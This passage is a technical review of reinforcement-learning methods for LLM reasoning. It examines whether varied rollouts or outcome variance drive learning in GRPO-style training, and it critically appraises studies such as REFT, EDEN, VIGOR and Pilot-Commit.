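| Type of task | Groups | Zero-variance groups | AUROC after ten commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object | 24 | 13 | 0.62 |
| Move two objects | 20 | 13 | 0.91 |
| Cool an object, then place it | 19 | 5 | 0.48 |
| Clean an object, then place it | 18 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Heat an object, then place it | 11 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 8 | 2 | 1.00 |

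The two perfect scores are based on three zero-variance groups in total. Of the four task types with at least five such groups, three have an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, close to chance. The overall figure therefore seems to depend heavily on the two-object tasks. It may also partly reflect differences between task types. Zero variance occurred in 65% of the two-object groups but only 26% of the cooling groups, so a score that merely identified the task type would beat chance.

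Near-identical beginnings are a fairly good sign that a group will have zero variance, but varied beginnings only modestly raise the odds that it will be useful. After ten commands, 17 of the 21 groups (81%) that scored below 0.12 had zero variance, compared with 22 of the other 79 (28%).

Groups in which every rollout failed explain most of this. Only 10 of these 25 groups scored below 0.12, and the other 15 looked like mixed groups. Eight rollouts can search a house in eight different ways without any of them completing the task. Conversely, four mixed groups scored below 0.12. All four came from one-object tasks in which every rollout searched the drawers in the same order for ten commands before some succeeded and others failed.

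Zhai and Wang repeated the measurement with 16 rollouts per task. The highest correlation for edit distance fell slightly, to 0.37, and the number of zero-variance groups fell only from 39 to 38. If the model had a moderate chance of success on most of these tasks, doubling the number of rollouts would have removed many of the zero-variance groups. This suggests that the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on the remaining 38 tasks.

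### Stopping uniform groups early

Zhai and Wang turned the correlation into a rule they call a gate. If a group's score is below 0.12 after ten commands, the system stops all eight rollouts and leaves the group out of the update. On the 100 recorded groups, the gate would have saved 11.3% of the commands by stopping groups that had nothing to contribute, compared with 23.1% for perfect foresight. It would also have stopped four mixed groups by mistake, saving another 2.7% of the commands but reducing the overall size of the advantages by 3.3%. Stopping a similar number of groups at random would have reduced it by about 12%.

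They then trained the model with and without the gate, for 60 steps of ten tasks each, and repeated the comparison with four random seeds. The gate stopped an average of 106 of the 600 groups, and training finished 10.7% faster. Success on 50 held-out tasks was 44.0% with the gate and 41.5% without it.

The time saving is consistent, since it appeared with every seed and ranged from 9% to 14%. The evidence for the 2.5-point gain is weak. The differences for the four seeds were +6, +4, +2 and −2 points, and Zhai and Wang report that the average isn't statistically significant. Each held-out task is worth 2 points, so the gain is about one extra task. Ordinary training added only 2 points to the untrained model's 39.5%, which left little learning for the gate to improve on.

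They attribute the possible gain to how the training loss is averaged, not to varied behaviour. The average covers every rollout in a batch, including those with zero advantage, which contribute nothing and so shrink the gradient. The gate reduced the share of zero-advantage rollouts from about 40% to 28%, so the share that contributed rose from 60% to 72%. That should make the gradient 1.20 times as long, and they measured 1.16. Any method of dropping zero-variance groups would have the same effect, including DAPO's filter, which the baseline in this comparison didn't use.

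It is less clear that a longer gradient would produce a better model. Zhai and Wang used the AdamW optimizer, which divides each update by the recent typical size of the gradient, so it takes almost the same steps if the gradient is 16% longer throughout training.

### Text distance and reward within a group

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, asked whether solutions that differ more in content also differ more in reward. For each problem, they calculated the rank correlation, across all pairs of solutions, between the cosine distance of the two embeddings and the difference in reward. For most problems the correlation was low or not statistically significant. With a second embedding model, they judged diversity and reward to be unrelated for over 80% of problems. They take this as a reason to add diversity to the reward, since the reward doesn't reflect it.

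One of their examples asks for the largest remainder when 2015 is divided by a smaller positive integer. One solution tries divisors near half of 2015 and finds that 1008 leaves 1007. Another adds a general argument. The largest possible remainder for a divisor m is m − 1, which occurs only when m divides 2016, and the largest such m below 2015 is 1008. The two solutions scored 2.103 and 2.110, respectively.

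The reward combined a score for formatting with a score for correctness that was higher for shorter correct solutions. Two correct solutions therefore usually had slightly different rewards, and a rank correlation ranks one above the other even when the gap is only 0.007. In groups where the solutions were all correct or all wrong, the test mostly compared embeddings with length.

The test could also easily have missed a moderate relationship. Chen and colleagues trained with six solutions per problem, which gives 15 pairs. If they used groups of that size for the analysis, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.5 to be significant. The usual significance calculation is also unreliable here because the pairs aren't independent: each solution appears in five of them. The result would be more fairly described as "no relationship detected" than as "unrelated".

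The result concerns pairs of solutions to one problem, so it doesn't show whether groups with more varied texts have a larger σ. Zhai and Wang's comparison of whole groups is closer to that question. If text distance is unrelated to reward, embeddings may contain useful information that the reward lacks, as Chen and colleagues believe. But they may equally contain information, such as tone or layout, that doesn't affect whether the model learns to solve the problem.

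### Solution diversity across models

Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared whole models in *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning*. They gave 500 problems from the MATH set to 12 open models and sampled 16 solutions per problem from each. They measured diversity as the number of different formulas in the 16 solutions divided by the total number of formulas.

They compared this with Potential@16. Each model first attempts every problem once, always choosing the most probable token. Potential@16 is the share of the failed problems that the model then solves in at least one of 16 sampled attempts. For example, if a model fails 200 problems on the first attempt and then solves 120 of them in at least one of the 16 samples, its Potential@16 is 0.6.

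Among models that solved more than 40% of the problems on the first attempt, potential rose with diversity, and a linear fit explained 81% of the variation in potential. The relationship was not significant among weaker models. Yao and colleagues conclude that diversity contributes directly to better performance after reinforcement learning.

The data don't show that models with more varied formulas gain more from training, because Potential@16 describes a model before training and Yao and colleagues didn't train the 12 models to compare their gains. Only mixed groups produce an update, so Potential@16 approximates the share of unmastered problems that would give a mixed group at G = 16. The finding therefore links varied formulas to how many groups would produce a signal, as Kim and No's argument predicts.

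There are also at most a dozen data points, from model families with different amounts of mathematical training, which could affect both diversity and potential. A possible explanation for the lack of a relationship among weaker models is that most of their formulas probably come from wrong solutions, so variety among them is weak evidence of how close the model is to a right one.

### How diversity changes as accuracy rises

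Yao and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on grade-school problems. Its test accuracy rose from 57.6% to 88.7%, while its formula diversity fell from 92 to 75 on a scale of 0 to 100. Formula diversity was associated with higher potential across models, but it fell as this model improved.

Other teams report similar falls. In the DAPO run by Liu and colleagues, 182 of the 256 groups in the first training step had at least two different wrong answers. Later in training the number fell as low as 54. Part of that fall occurs because a more accurate model makes fewer errors that could differ. In a group of ten, a model that solves a problem half the time makes at least two errors 99% of the time, compared with 26% for a model that solves it 90% of the time.

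In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and kept a running count of the questions solved and the different answers given. They compared these counts with those from the same number of samples drawn from the untrained models. The models in training solved questions faster at first, but the untrained models eventually solved more. The models in training also gave fewer different answers, and the gap was even clearer on questions to which every answer so far had been wrong. More frequent correct answers can't explain the gap on those questions.

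A question with only wrong answers gives no reward signal, so rewards on that question can't have caused the model to narrow its answers. Song and colleagues conclude that the narrowing spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones. This complicates forecasts based on a single group, since its diversity partly depends on what the model has learned from other groups.

The loss of diversity can also begin before reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues measured the average embedding distance between the final responses of each of three Olmo 3 versions at each stage of training. Two versions went through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example responses), then preference training (learning from pairs of better and worse responses), and then reinforcement learning. The third, RL-Zero, had only reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original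 model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning therefore accounted for little of the average loss, and in the Think version it slightly increased diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this version had little diversity left to lose by then. The effect of reinforcement learning varied widely between tasks. On grade-school mathematics, it removed 37% of the original diversity from the Instruct version.

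RL-Zero kept most of its diversity but gained little accuracy on those problems. Its variants answered 49% to 61% correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the original model and 93% for Think, so it isn't a clear example of a model that became much more accurate without losing diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues also checked how much of the fall in diversity came from removing wrong responses. When they compared only correct responses, 83% of the fall remained on a test of following instructions and 38% remained on a set of short programming problems. Most of the fall in a group's diversity can therefore come from fewer errors on one task and from less variety among correct answers on another.

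Saha and colleagues compared the reasoning of models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions with that of models trained by RLVR. At nearly every one of about 10,000 branching points, the RLVR models more strongly favored one continuation over the other. Smaller sampling experiments confirmed that they also followed fewer distinct branches for the same number of samples. Yet in maze tasks, RLVR made models better at obeying the rules and at turning back from dead ends, so the narrowing went along with more reliable reasoning.

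### Why correlations over time mislead

These trends mean that a single training run can support opposite conclusions about diversity. Early in training, diversity is usually high, accuracy is low and the model improves quickly. Later, diversity is lower, accuracy is higher and improvement is slower. Across training steps, diversity therefore correlates negatively with accuracy, which seems to show that it is harmful, but positively with the speed of improvement, which seems to show that it helps.

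Both correlations could come entirely from training progress. Anything else that changes steadily during a run, including the step number, would produce similar correlations. Saha and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Jin and colleagues found a negative correlation between performance and entropy during training, though it varied by task. Such a correlation doesn't show whether the model would have learned more from a more varied group at a given point in training.

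A fairer comparison would use groups from the same training step, but one group's update changes the model so little that evaluation noise would hide its effect on held-out accuracy. Researchers would have to build whole runs from more varied or less varied groups, which would make the study an experiment rather than a correlational one.

### Difficulty, answer space and temperature

Comparing groups at one moment removes the effect of time but leaves other confounds, factors that affect both diversity and learning. The most important is problem difficulty, which affects σ and error diversity and also seems to affect semantic diversity. In the Think version of Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning left 36% of the original diversity on grade-school problems, which the model solved 92% of the time, and 54% on geometry problems, which it solved 50% of the time.

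A researcher who pools easy and medium problems could find that groups with more varied texts have larger reward spreads simply because easy problems produce similar texts and all-correct groups, even if varied reasoning has no effect of its own. Comparing groups from problems with the same success rate avoids this confound. Liu and colleagues come closest to this with their problems that had no correct solution, but even those problems may differ in their true success rates.

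Another confound is the answer space, meaning the range of plausible answers to a question. Song and colleagues found that, even with many samples, untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. The range also differs between contests, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, while answers in the Harvard–MIT tournament can be fractions or longer expressions.

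This could matter for the quartile analysis, because training also helped more often on some contests than on others. Among the problems with no correct solution at first, DAPO training led to a correct one on 13 of 30 AIME problems (43%) but only 4 of 21 Harvard–MIT tournament problems (19%). If AIME problems also tend to produce more varied wrong answers, sorting by error diversity would partly sort the problems by contest. Repeating the analysis within each contest would test this, although each quartile would then contain only a handful of problems.

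Sampling temperature can also create a correlation between diversity and σ. Raising the temperature makes texts more varied and usually adds errors. On a problem the model almost always solves, a few more errors turn some all-correct groups into mixed ones, so both measures rise even if the model finds no new approach.

Each of these studies kept the temperature fixed for its main comparison, so temperature can't explain the correlations across problems. But the choice of temperature limits how far the results apply to other settings. Liu and colleagues measured error diversity at a temperature of 0.7 but trained at 1.0, so their training groups were probably more varied than those they analysed. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every Olmo model at 0.6, though the recommended setting for the original model is 1.0, so they probably underestimated its diversity and how much diversity later fell.

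A shared temperature also affects models differently. Yao and colleagues used 0.9 for all 12, but at that setting a model that gives one token nearly all the probability at each step will produce samples that barely vary, while a less certain model's samples will vary a great deal. Differences in diversity between models therefore partly reflect each model's confidence, which probably also affects how often 16 samples include a correct solution.

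## Experiments that change which rollouts the model learns from

Correlational studies can't show whether diversity causes learning, because problem difficulty, answer format and the stage of training all vary with it. Several teams have therefore changed how varied the training data is, while keeping the usual reward for correct answers, and compared the results. Some vary the text of the rollouts, or of the examples that the model imitates beforehand, while others allocate more rollouts to problems with mixed outcomes.

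### Training on the most or least varied half

In the simplest experiment of this kind, Hu and colleagues had the model generate twice as many rollouts per problem as a group needs, which would be 16 at their usual group size of eight. In one training run they kept the half with the highest textual and equational diversity, and in another they kept the half with the lowest. Both runs generated the same number of rollouts.

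The high-diversity run scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics benchmarks and 2.6 points higher on tests outside mathematics. Hu and colleagues took this as a reason to add a diversity bonus to the reward.

The filter also changed the outcomes, however. In the high-diversity run, the share of all-correct groups was 1.1 points lower and that of all-wrong groups was 3.1 points lower, so mixed groups were 4.2 points more common. The filter probably caused part of this shift directly. If only one of 16 rollouts is correct, a random half would include it 50% of the time. But a correct solution may well contain formulas that the failed ones lack, so the high-diversity filter would tend to keep it and the low-diversity filter would tend to drop it.

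The experiment therefore changed semantic and outcome diversity together, and the gain could come from either. It also compared only the two extremes, with no run that kept a random half of the rollouts, so the 1.8 points could reflect either harm from near-copies or a benefit from variety.

### A different first word

Kim and No vary the text by changing one token per rollout. They found that an unlikely first token lowers accuracy only slightly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 85.4% of grade-school problems right when forced to begin with its twentieth most probable first token, compared with 87.7% when it began with its most probable one, which it would normally choose about 50,000 times as often. Across nine combinations of model and problem set, the gap in accuracy was at most 6.3 points.

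This may hold only for instruction-trained models. The base version of Gemma4-31B, which lacks that training, fell from 70.0% with its top-ranked opener to 55.3% with its twentieth-ranked.

Their method, REFT, works as follows:

1. For each problem, list the model's 20 most probable first tokens.
2. Pick four of them at random, with equal chances.
3. Generate the same number of rollouts from each (two in a group of eight, four in a group of 16), and sample every later token as usual.
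4. Grade the rollouts and compute the advantages as in ordinary GRPO or DAPO.

Each of the 20 candidates has a one-in-five chance of appearing in a group. Raising the temperature can't achieve this, because even at a temperature of 2.0, the twentieth token has only a 1.4% chance of appearing in a group of eight.

GRPO's formula assumes that the model drew every token from its own probabilities. A standard correction would shrink the influence of rollouts that begin with tokens the model rarely chooses. Kim and No omit it because it would remove nearly all the influence of the rollouts they wanted to add.

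On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 80.14% before training, 84.53% after GRPO and 86.28% after GRPO with REFT. REFT's gain of 1.75 points over GRPO alone is equivalent to 23 of the 1,319 test problems. The gain was small but consistent. Over three training seeds, accuracy averaged 84.56% with GRPO alone and 86.23% with REFT added, with standard deviations of about 0.3 points.

The gains look larger on harder tests, partly because of how Kim and No average them. The table shows results from three seeds for the same model after training on a larger set of math problems.

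| Test | Problems | GRPO | GRPO with REFT | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 59.7% | 61.1% | 7.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 43.3% | 50.0% | 2.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 8.9% | 15.6% | 2.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 4.4% | 6.7% | 0.7 |

Kim and No report an average gain of 4.24 points, with the four tests weighted equally. If all 600 problems counted equally, the gain would be 2.1 points. A single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on its own test and 0.8 points in the average, and Pass@1 is based on only one attempt at it.

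REFT also raised the average over the same four tests by 4.1 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and by 5.7 points for a newer 9-billion-parameter one. In programming, where the reward was the share of tests passed, it improved two models in all 12 comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.2 points.

A method that raises Pass@1 can still reduce the number of problems the model solves when given many attempts. REFT mostly avoided this. Across six combinations of model and training method, it raised Pass@64 by an average of 0.59 points on GSM8K and 3.13 points on the harder tests. In one of the six, Pass@64 on GSM8K fell from 98.48% to 98.41%, a difference of one problem.

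### Other ways of varying the text

Kim and No compared REFT with several alternatives on GSM8K, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and groups of eight rollouts. The last column gives the time to generate the rollouts for one step, relative to GRPO, where they measured it.

| Training rollouts | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 84.53 | 95.38 | 98.64 | 1.00 |
| REFT | 86.28 | 96.13 | 99.39 | 1.00 |
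| Different temperature for each rollout | 85.06 | 95.45 | 98.33 | 3.80 |
| Higher temperature at uncertain tokens | 85.67 | 95.68 | 97.95 | 1.34 |
| Branching at uncertain tokens | 84.61 | 96.06 | 97.73 | 4.81 |
| Temperature 2.0 at the first token only | 85.59 | 95.83 | 98.56 | – |
| REFT's scheme at the second token | 85.29 | 95.60 | 98.48 | – |
| REFT's scheme at the most uncertain early token | 85.37 | 95.45 | 97.95 | – |

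REFT raised Pass@1, Pass@8 and Pass@64, while every other alternative raised the first two but lowered Pass@64. At Pass@64, the GRPO model failed on 18 problems, the REFT model on eight and the branching model on 30.

These results are evidence against the idea that any added variety helps. Branching at uncertain tokens opens a second branch when the model gives two tokens similar probabilities, and discards the branch if the text of its next 20 to 50 tokens is too similar to the original, yet it barely changed Pass@1. The results for the alternatives appear to come from single runs, and many of the gaps between them are well under one point, so their exact order means little.

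The number of openers per group also affects Pass@1, which was 86.28% with four openers, 85.82% with eight openers and one rollout each, and 84.23% with a single random opener shared by all eight rollouts, slightly below ordinary GRPO. The single-opener run still used many openers over the course of training, so the benefit seems to require different openers within a group. Drawing from 100 candidate openers instead of 20 also hurt results. Pass@1 was 85.14%, and Pass@8 was 94.92%, below the GRPO score of 95.38%.

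Kim and No tested whether REFT helps only by stopping GRPO from repeatedly reinforcing the most common opener, by leaving the first token out of the training loss. Ordinary GRPO hardly changed, scoring 84.61%. REFT with the same change scored 85.75%, keeping about two-thirds of its gain. Most of the benefit must therefore come from what the model learns from the text after the opener.

### How a varied opening produces a mixed group

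Varied text can change outcomes without making the average rollout any better. Suppose a problem has four plausible openers, one of which leads to a correct answer 40% of the time while the other three never do. Suppose also that ordinary sampling begins all eight rollouts with the model's most probable opener, and that each of the four is equally likely to be that opener. REFT begins two rollouts with each opener.

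| | Ordinary sampling | REFT |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that all eight rollouts fail | 75% | 36% |

With ordinary sampling, the whole group depends on one opener, which is bad three times in four. REFT always includes the good opener, and the two rollouts that start from it both fail with probability 0.6² = 36%. If the opener made no difference on any given problem, the two columns would be identical. So varied text helps in this way only when some routes through a problem work better than others.

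The training runs fit this account. Kim and No split the zero-variance groups into all-correct and all-wrong ones. As training went on, all-wrong groups became rarer with REFT than with ordinary sampling, even where the total share of zero-variance groups was about the same. In those cases, the gain can't come from a higher share of groups producing an update. With REFT, more of the zero-variance groups come from problems the model has mastered and fewer from problems it has yet to solve.

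The fall in all-wrong groups could also be a result of the gain rather than its cause, because a better model produces fewer of them. Sampling both ways from the same saved model at several points in training would help distinguish these explanations.

REFT changed several kinds of diversity at once. The embeddings of its rollouts stayed farther apart throughout training, and in a run with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, its groups contained more distinct final answers. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the average gradient norm was 36% larger (0.049 against 0.036). This is the most direct evidence that varied text can go with a larger update. Some of the increase may come from the openers, because raising the probability of a token the model almost never chooses requires a large gradient. The training software used a form of AdamW, which largely cancels differences in gradient norm, so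 the larger gradient probably doesn't explain the higher scores by itself.

### Noise in the model's input

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Rollouts*, disturb the model's input instead of its first word. A language model converts each input token into an embedding before processing it. (These embeddings are inputs to the model, unlike the ones that researchers use to compare finished solutions.) Their method, EDEN, adds one extra embedding after the problem text for some of the rollouts:

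1. Generate 12 ordinary rollouts and four disturbed ones for each problem.
2. For the disturbed rollouts, take the embedding of a real token, called the anchor, and add random noise whose length is 12% or 18% of the anchor's. All four rollouts share the anchor, but each gets its own noise.
3. Grade all 16 rollouts and compute their advantages together.
4. Keep only the disturbed rollouts with the largest positive or negative advantages in the whole batch, and scale those advantages down.
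5. Update the model as if it had produced every rollout from the undisturbed problem.

Compared with GRPO, EDEN raised the average Pass@1 over six mathematics tests from 58.9% to 61.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 64.9% to 65.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Pass@8 rose by 3.1 and 3.6 percentage points, respectively.

About three-quarters of the smaller model's average gain in Pass@1 comes from one test, AMC, where it solved nine more of 83 problems with EDEN. The larger model solved two fewer on the same test. The gains in Pass@8 are more convincing, since neither model's score fell on any of the six tests. On the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, each model solved four more within 256 attempts.

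Zero-variance groups became less common, as with Hu and colleagues' filter. At step 2,000, they made up 53% of groups with EDEN and 58% with GRPO. The disturbed rollouts also had more varied wording. Before any training, correct disturbed rollouts spread about 1.6 times as widely as ordinary ones on a measure based on four-word phrases.

Controls on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over two tests, show that disturbance alone isn't enough.

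| Disturbed rollouts | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 45.67 | 66.36 |
| Shared anchor plus noise (EDEN) | 47.95 | 69.01 |
| Shared anchor, no noise | 45.42 | 66.51 |
| Noise, no anchor | 43.39 | 65.45 |
| New random anchor for every rollout | 43.86 | 65.81 |

Giving every rollout a new random anchor did worse than GRPO, even though it should scatter the rollouts more widely than a shared anchor. The gain from replacing a quarter of the group with disturbed rollouts disappeared when half the group was replaced.

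Step 4 makes the experiment harder to interpret as a test of varied text. Rarer outcomes get larger advantages, so the filter favours disturbed rollouts with unusual results. When Liu and colleagues removed the filter, accuracy fell from 47.0% to 45.6%, so some of EDEN's gain comes from selecting by outcome rather than from varying the text.

The same study also raised the GRPO group size from 8 to 32, which increases outcome diversity by making unanimous groups rarer. Pass@1 rose only from 45.3% to 45.8%, and Pass@8 fell from 67.9% to 66.2%. This may be partly because the model solves many of its training problems about half the time, so groups of eight usually contain both correct and incorrect answers already.

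### Varied examples before reinforcement learning

Most reasoning models learn to imitate worked solutions through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning (RL) begins. In the Olmo 3 models, this stage removed more diversity than any later one. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) ask whether more varied examples leave the model better prepared for RL in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*.

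Simple text rules give each solution a "fingerprint" that records which kinds of step it takes, where they occur and which follows which. To build the varied set, the selection program clusters the fingerprints and repeatedly adds the solution farthest from those already chosen. To build the similar set, it takes solutions from one dense region. Both sets come from the same pool and have the same size, and the models then go through identical reinforcement learning.

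Training OLMo3-7B on logic puzzles produced one large effect. On puzzle types absent from the imitation stage, Pass@8 was 16.9 points higher after training on varied examples. Across the whole puzzle test, the model trained on varied examples solved 1,133 questions that the other missed, and missed 53 that the other solved. These results come from single runs.

In a more controlled comparison, one model wrote every candidate solution, so differences in who wrote the solutions can't explain the result. Training the student model to imitate varied examples still raised its average Pass@8 over ten mathematics contests by 3.4 to 6.2 points, depending on the number of examples.

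Zhang and colleagues also checked for mixed outcomes before reinforcement learning started, by sampling eight solutions to each of 64 mathematics problems. The model trained on varied examples produced both right and wrong solutions on 35 problems, compared with 30 for the model trained on similar examples and 33 for the model before imitation. Its average accuracy was slightly lower, so greater skill doesn't explain the extra mixed groups. A difference of five problems could easily be chance, but a separate check on the puzzles found a difference in the same direction.

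The varied and similar sets are extremes, like the two halves in Hu and colleagues' filter, so comparisons on three public collections of solutions better show the practical benefit. Selection by fingerprint beat the similar set by 4.9 to 18.5 points on mathematics tests. Its relative gains over random selection and several other selection rules were only 1.2% to 10.8%, or 0.6 to 5.4 points for a model that scores 50%. Much of the gap with the similar set therefore seems to come from the harm done by repetitive examples.

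One of the rules that performed worse than the fingerprints chose solutions with widely spaced text embeddings. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that embedding distance is a weak guide to differences in strategy. But the experiment selected solutions from the whole pool rather than within each problem, so a varied set may also cover a wider range of problems, and the effect of varied methods can't be separated from the effect of varied subjects.

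### Sending rollouts to problems with mixed outcomes

Researchers who focus on outcomes usually ignore the text of the rollouts. Because σ is largest when half the rollouts for a problem succeed, they try to give such problems a larger share of the samples.

Jiang and colleagues allocate rollouts in rounds with a method called VIGOR. Every problem in the batch first gets two rollouts. The half with the highest reward variance get four more, the highest-variance half of those get eight more, and the highest-variance half of that group get 16 more. Each round uses the same number of rollouts, and the average is eight per problem.

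| Share of problems | Rollouts each |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 6 |
| 1/8 | 14 |
| 1/8 | 30 |

Two rollouts give a rough estimate of a problem's success rate. If the model solves a problem half the time, it has only a 50% chance of producing one success and one failure, so the first filter will often drop the kind of problem the method is meant to find. At success rates of 10% or 90%, that chance is 18%.

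With the same number of rollouts, VIGOR's average score over six mathematics tests was 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than GRPO's across four models. Its main benefit was learning faster, and on Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO needed 2.3 times as many rollouts to reach a target accuracy. On programming problems with Qwen3-8B, averaged over three seeds, VIGOR ended at 45.7%, and GRPO needed 1.49 times as many rollouts as VIGOR to reach GRPO's final score of 44.0%.

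The 3-billion-parameter model had the largest gain, 1.3 points, but more than half of it came from the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. Its accuracy on the 500-problem MATH test fell from 66.2% to 65.4%. Jiang and colleagues also picked each method's best checkpoint (saved version of the model) by its average score on the tests, which inflates all the scores somewhat.

They included the control that Hu and colleagues' experiment lacks. The model learned more slowly when they gave the extra rollouts to random problems, or to problems chosen by difficulty, than when they chose the problems by variance. Uneven allocation alone therefore doesn't explain the gain.

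About 20% of VIGOR's rollouts still gave no signal. Jiang and colleagues tried three other schedules, including one that adjusted to the share of these wasted rollouts, but all ended with worse results than the original schedule. They conclude that continuing to concentrate on the highest-variance problems matters more than reducing waste.

### Screening problems with a small sample

Pilot-Commit, a method from Kim and colleagues, uses trial rollouts to choose which problems to train on. In one setting, each step begins with 16 rollouts on each of 384 problems. The method then selects 128 problems with trial success rates between 12.5% and 75% and generates 48 more rollouts for each. This takes 12,288 rollouts per step, compared with 8,192 for GRPO with 64 per problem and 24,576 for DAPO, which generates 64 for every candidate before discarding problems whose rollouts all succeed or all fail.

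With 64 or 128 rollouts per problem, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many rollouts as Pilot-Commit to reach the same accuracy target. With 16 per problem, it needed only 1.0 to 1.4 times as many, because the trial uses up half of a problem's rollouts. Most other research uses groups of 8 or 16, so the smaller figures are the relevant ones for comparison with that work.

The saving in time can differ from the saving in rollouts because one method's steps can take longer than another's. For the 14-billion-parameter model with 64 rollouts per problem, a Pilot-Commit step took 299 seconds and a GRPO step took 248. But Pilot-Commit reached the target after about 175 steps, and GRPO after about 500. Multiplying steps by seconds per step gives roughly 15 hours for Pilot-Commit and 34 hours for GRPO.

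The average reward spread stayed higher with Pilot-Commit than with GRPO throughout training, and the model improved faster per step. So far this supports σ as a guide to useful problems. Some of the results point the other way:

- DAPO trains only on mixed groups, yet in two of the eight settings it never reached the target that GRPO reached.
- Changing the upper limit on the trial success rate, or removing it altogether, made little difference to final accuracy.
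- With the total number of rollouts per step held constant, different splits between trial and commitment also ended at similar accuracy.

Choosing problems by variance mostly changed how quickly the model reached a given level, then, and changed the final level much less.

Pilot-Commit performed best per rollout and per training step, but GRPO performed best per problem read from the training set, because Pilot-Commit screens many problems that it doesn't use. Over 1,000 steps, GRPO went through its 85,000 problems about 1.5 times and Pilot-Commit about 6.2 times, partly because Pilot-Commit permanently removed problems that the model had solved in every trial rollout. Researchers with few problems and plenty of computing power could reasonably prefer GRPO.

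### Sending rollouts to problems without mixed outcomes

Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, also keep the total budget fixed but allocate it in the opposite way. They argue that a problem already provides a signal once its rollouts include both a right and a wrong answer, so the remaining rollouts should go to problems whose answers so far are all right or all wrong.

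The example has four problems and 16 rollouts. GRPO would give each problem four rollouts. The alternative method stops sampling two of the problems after two rollouts each because they have already split. It gives the other two problems five and seven rollouts, which raises the chance that they will split as well.

This could matter for many problems, because Llama3.2-3B-Instruct needed at least eight attempts to find its first correct solution to more than 28% of the problems in the MATH training set.

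AdaRoll-GRPO decides after every rollout which problem to sample next. It keeps a running estimate of each problem's success rate, along with the uncertainty in that estimate, and chooses using a policy computed before training. The policy can have different goals, such as maximising the lowest reward variance in the batch or maximising the number of problems with at least one correct rollout.

A third goal is to raise the smallest per-problem sum of squared advantages in the batch. GRPO divides by σ, so the squared advantages in a mixed group average 1 and sum to the number of rollouts in the group. In a unanimous group they sum to 0. In practice, this means getting a mixed group for every problem, then giving all problems similar numbers of rollouts, whatever their σ.

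Moradi Kalarde and colleagues report consistent improvements over GRPO with the same total number of rollouts. Jiang and colleagues report improvements from concentrating on problems whose rollouts have already split. The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because extra rollouts can produce an update on a unanimous problem that had none, while on a split problem they make the existing update less noisy, since the part of the contrast due to chance shrinks as the group grows. Neither result shows that the problems with the highest σ are the best.

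### Size, cost and reliability of the gains

Methods that vary the text have improved accuracy somewhat more than methods that choose problems by variance. REFT added about 1.7 points on GSM8K and 3 to 5 points on its average of four harder tests. EDEN added 0.6 and 2.4 points at Pass@1 and more at Pass@8. VIGOR added at most 1.3 points, and Pilot-Commit's main result is that it uses fewer rollouts.

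These numbers come from different models, training problems and tests, so the comparison is only rough. Kim and No compared REFT with other ways of varying the text, while Jiang and colleagues compared VIGOR with other ways of handling uninformative problems. Testing REFT and VIGOR in one system, separately and together, would be fairer and would show whether combining them works better than using either alone. It might, since REFT changes how the model samples a group and VIGOR changes how large the group is.

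REFT adds almost no computation, the least of these methods, and its solutions were about 6% shorter on average in three measured runs. VIGOR generates the same number of rollouts as GRPO. Hu and colleagues' filter generates twice as many rollouts as it trains on, which makes it useful as an experiment but computationally heavy as a method. Filtering by outcome also requires extra rollouts. Jiang and colleagues found that PODS, which samples a large pool and keeps the rollouts with the most varied rewards, needed 5.3 times as many rollouts as VIGOR to reach the same accuracy.

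The evidence for REFT is also the best replicated, with three seeds for each of three models. Its small gain on 1,319 GSM8K problems is more trustworthy than its larger gains on the AIME, where the ranges across seeds overlapped for the two 3-billion-parameter models. Kim and colleagues got more reliable results from small tests by averaging 32 attempts at each AIME and AMC problem. This removes much of the luck in individual attempts, but 30 problems are still a small sample.

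### Whether any experiment separates the two kinds of diversity

None of these experiments varies one kind of diversity while holding the other fixed. The methods that vary the text also changed the outcomes wherever the researchers checked. Hu and colleagues' filter and EDEN reduced the share of zero-variance groups, REFT reduced the share of all-wrong groups, and varied examples seem to have made mixed groups more common before reinforcement learning began. The methods that choose problems by variance don't alter how the model writes its solutions, but the model could easily write more varied solutions to the problems they choose. Jiang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues don't report how varied the texts were.

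REFT comes closest to isolating the effect of varied text at a fixed σ. In the runs where its total share of zero-variance groups matched that of ordinary sampling, something other than the number of useful groups must explain the gain. But the groups still differed in which problems they came from and how many rollouts succeeded, so these runs don't isolate the effect.

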